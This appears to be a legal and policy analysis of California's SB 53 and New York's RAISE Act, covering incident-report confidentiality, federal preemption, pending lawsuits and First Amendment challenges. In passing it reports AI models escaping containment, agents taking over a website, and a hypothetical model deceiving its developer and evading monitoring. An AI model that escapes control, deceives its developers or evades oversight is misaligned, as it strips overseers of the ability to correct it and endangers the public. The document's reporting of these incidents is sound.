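Both state laws keep incident reports confidential, so the public can't react to incidents it doesn't otherwise hear about. In July 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, KQED reported. Meta disclosed a similar case within days, when the subject was already in the news.

Voluntary disclosure was incomplete even at OpenAI. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that linked the company to an earlier incident it had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May.

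Customers and journalists can also end up punishing candor. A developer that describes its failures in detail gives critics material to quote, while one that finds none, or never looks, appears safer. A rival that saw the attorney general sue OpenAI might well publish less, which is a reason to require the same disclosures from every developer. Strengthening SB 53, as OpenAI has requested, would move somewhat in that direction.

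Even well-informed customers have few alternatives. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, and the highest grade any of them received from the Future of Life Institute was a C+. A customer who left OpenAI over its weakened pause pledge would find that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too. A business that has built its software around one model would also have to pay to rebuild and retest that software to switch to another.

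News of a dangerous model does not always hurt its developer. A company that sells cybersecurity tools may attract customers when its model breaks into a well-defended network. After the Hugging Face hack, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit offered a cynical reading. As The Next Web summarized it, OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

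## Federal preemption and constitutional challenges

Congress could override SB 53, or a court could find it unconstitutional. Either would prevent California's attorney general from collecting the act's penalty, though journalists could still criticize developers. New York's RAISE Act faces the same risks. Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 by early December 2026, and no challenge to the RAISE Act is widely known. But xAI was asking a federal appeals court to block another California law on AI disclosure, and a broad ruling for the company would also weaken SB 53.

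A developer can wait until the attorney general seeks a penalty under SB 53 and then argue in its defense that the act is unconstitutional, rather than suing first.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or *preempts*, a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a law that states may not regulate a subject. A court can also find preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules.

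Each of these kinds of preemption requires a federal statute, or a rule that the executive branch issued with authority from Congress. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't cancel a state law unless Congress has given the president that power, and no statute gives him a general power to cancel state AI laws.

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, therefore works indirectly. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several tasks:

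- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce must deny states with such laws part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider whether they can require a state to stop enforcing its AI law for as long as it receives a grant.
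- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). But the tasks it gives the Commerce Department and the FCC are plainly relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

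The FCC would have trouble preempting either law, because Congress gave it authority over communications, not AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's attempt to preempt all state net neutrality laws after the commission had given up its authority to regulate the subject. The grant condition is a more practical threat. SB 53 would remain law, but California would have promised not to enforce it. The state could challenge such a condition, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to set the terms of federal spending.

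### The Justice Department's task force

The US attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in a memo to Justice Department staff (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The task force can't suspend a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The referral isn't strictly necessary, because the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed.

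In April 2026 the department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law. This appears to be the first time since the order that the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by making companies discriminate by race and sex.

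That argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. The department could claim that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce. A First Amendment claim would be harder for it to bring alone because the speech rights belong to the developers. It would probably need a developer to sue.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute, but it has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Two legislative drafts from 2026 included concessions in exchange for preemption.

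Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill on June 4. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

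SB 53 fits that description well, at least in its rules on frameworks and internal use. California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law do not, because they apply to every kind of business. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on those laws, so it would have a good chance of surviving. A three-year ban might not prevent later lawsuits over old violations of SB 53, since California law generally pauses the filing deadline while a statute prohibits the lawsuit.

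In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. California and New York would lose their disclosure laws, but the federal government would gain a blocking power that neither state has. Whether the public would be safer depends on how willing federal officials would be to use that power.

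Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, and little time remained before the current Congress ended.

### What SB 53 already concedes

California's legislature expected some of these challenges. Under section 5 of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This adds little, since the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect. But the section also has a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the rest of the act if a court strikes down a part.

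SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, the Defense Department might buy a special version of a model under a contract that forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the department about failures. If that model deceived its developer and escaped its monitoring, the developer could argue that the contract prevented it from reporting to the state. Federal agencies could therefore create small exemptions without any new law, although the word "strictly" should rule out contracts that merely make reporting awkward.

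SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services (OES) accept a federal substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. It works as follows:

1. OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's.
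2. A developer tells OES that it intends to follow the federal standard instead.
3. As far as the developer meets the federal standard, it counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section.
4. If it falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, OES must withdraw the designation.

The fourth step could give a federal guidance document more force in California than it has under federal law. A developer could normally ignore voluntary guidance, but the state's attorney general could sue a developer that chose this route and then failed to follow the guidance. However, the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might receive less information than it does now.

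Under the clause, a federal standard can replace only California's incident reporting requirements. A developer would still have to meet the state's requirements for a safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The clause has no effect until a suitable federal standard exists.

### Is a safety framework compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. How much a state has to prove depends on what it makes a company say. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can usually require factual, uncontroversial information about the company's own products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial speech, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without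 going much further than necessary. For most other compelled speech, they apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws meet that standard.

A challenger would argue that courts should apply strict scrutiny to SB 53 because deciding at what point a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths requires a prediction, and experts disagree sharply about how dangerous frontier models are.

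The best precedent for a challenger is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The case concerned a state law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. It reasoned that a company's beliefs do not become commercial speech just because the company writes them into a policy. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the disputed provisions and to pay about $345,000 toward X's legal fees.

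The comparison is uncomfortable for California because a safety framework also records a company's judgments. The state can answer that SB 53 requires developers to disclose information about the safety of their own products, not their views on other people's political speech. Developers also choose their own thresholds, so the state does not make them endorse its opinion of the risk.

#### The climate ruling of November 2026

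Both sides can find support in a newer Ninth Circuit decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. It decided only which claims were likely to succeed, so the final outcome could differ.

The Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these reports as commercial speech because they were factual and mattered to investors. The court compared them to "product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). It also credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

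But the court rejected a second law that made companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events and make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. They thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

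Neither case was about AI, so applying them to SB 53 is inference. A catastrophic-risk assessment looks more like the rejected climate-risk report than a count of last year's emissions. California now has a stronger argument that voluntary disclosure is not enough, because developers had already tried it. The legislature found in SB 53 that their reports were not consistent or sufficient, and several companies have since weakened their voluntary safety pledges. But the state has no study showing that frontier AI disclosures reduce harm, and the court wanted such evidence.

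Developers generally prefer disclosure laws to the direct regulation the court suggested, such as mandatory safety standards, but the First Amendment may protect them better from disclosure laws. If courts strike down SB 53's reports, California could regulate developers' conduct instead, which raises fewer questions about speech.

#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

*xAI v. Bonta* is the case that could affect SB 53 soonest. It concerns AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI claims that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

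Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in early March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. California answered that the law served an important interest in transparency, and a brief supporting the state, described in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argued that xAI had already complied without apparent harm. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal on November 18, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

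Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo AI disclosure laws nationwide. A loss for California would hurt SB 53 more than a win would help it. If the state can't require a mostly factual summary of training data, it will struggle to defend a requirement to publish judgments about catastrophic risk. But a win might establish only that the state can require companies to disclose facts. A ruling based on xAI's trade secrets would matter less for SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind the federal courts in New York, though they might find it persuasive.

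### Does one state burden the whole country?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. In his order, Trump alleges that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". A challenger could also argue that because a developer releases the same model everywhere, California in effect sets the rules for the other 49 states.

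The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere faced most of the cost. The justices unanimously refused to adopt a rule that would invalidate nearly any state law with large effects outside the state.

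The justices split on whether the burden outweighed the benefit. Five of the nine thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, believed judges could not weigh money against a moral concern for animals, so the producers lost. Her reasoning is less helpful to SB 53, because a court can more easily compare compliance costs with a benefit to public safety.

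California should still win that comparison, because SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based, and writing a framework costs much less than rebuilding a pig farm. A developer can usually use the same documents to satisfy California and New York, and can meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed an interstate-commerce claim against the two climate laws.

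Unlike the pork law, which applied to sales in California, SB 53 does not mention any connection to the state in its definition of a frontier developer. A company that trained its model in Texas and had no staff or customers in California could object that the state was regulating conduct entirely outside its borders. But a court would probably read the act as requiring some connection, and the leading developers all do business in California.

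### Which duties are most exposed?

The interstate-commerce argument would apply to SB 53 as a whole, but some of the law's duties are much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than others. The ratings below are inferences from the rulings above.

| Duty under SB 53 | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish thresholds and mitigations in a safety framework | High | Requires predictions and judgments on a contested subject |
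| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | High to moderate | Reveals opinions about risk, but only from assessments the company has made |
| Send OES summaries of internal-use risk | Moderate | Confidential, but involves no product on sale |
| Make no misleading statements | Low for facts, higher for opinions | The state may punish deceptive commercial speech |
| Report critical safety incidents | Low | Mostly concerns events that have already happened |
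| Publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses | Low | Facts about a product |
| Protect whistleblowers | Low | Governs how a company treats its staff |

Even if the summaries sent to OES stay confidential, requiring them could still violate the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children, although the state kept those assessments confidential. But that law pushed companies to restrict what children could read, while the summaries cover risks such as a model evading its monitoring, which have little to do with access to speech.

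The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, so it looks safe from challenge by itself. But it depends on the duty to write a framework, which is the most vulnerable to challenge of the duties in the table. If a court struck down the duty to write one, a developer could withdraw its framework and would have nothing left to follow, even if the severability clause preserved the duty to follow it.

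### How the threat affects the choice of cases

An attorney general who loses the first case under a new law may no longer be able to enforce it. California faces this risk. It abandoned part of its social media law after *X Corp.* and paid the company's lawyers. The federal government has also offered states a financial reason not to enforce their AI laws. Attorney General Bonta's first major case against a frontier developer relies on older statutes. In announcing it, his office accused OpenAI of "knowingly" testing models without adequate safeguards. That charge concerns conduct, so it raises fewer First Amendment problems than a charge that a document is inadequate.

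No public evidence shows that Bonta left SB 53 out of that case to protect it from a constitutional challenge, and he had practical reasons to rely on the older laws. What follows is therefore inference about how a cautious attorney general would behave.

Such an official would probably avoid suing a developer over thresholds that were too vague, since the suit would invite a court to decide whether the state can demand a judgment about risk. A company that falsely claimed to have run a specific test would make a much better first defendant, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a factual lie about a product. Settling early would also avoid a ruling, but it would leave the law's constitutionality unresolved for the next case.

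Waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide *xAI v. Bonta* is also risky, because the time limit for a penalty claim over GPT-5.3-Codex could run out first.
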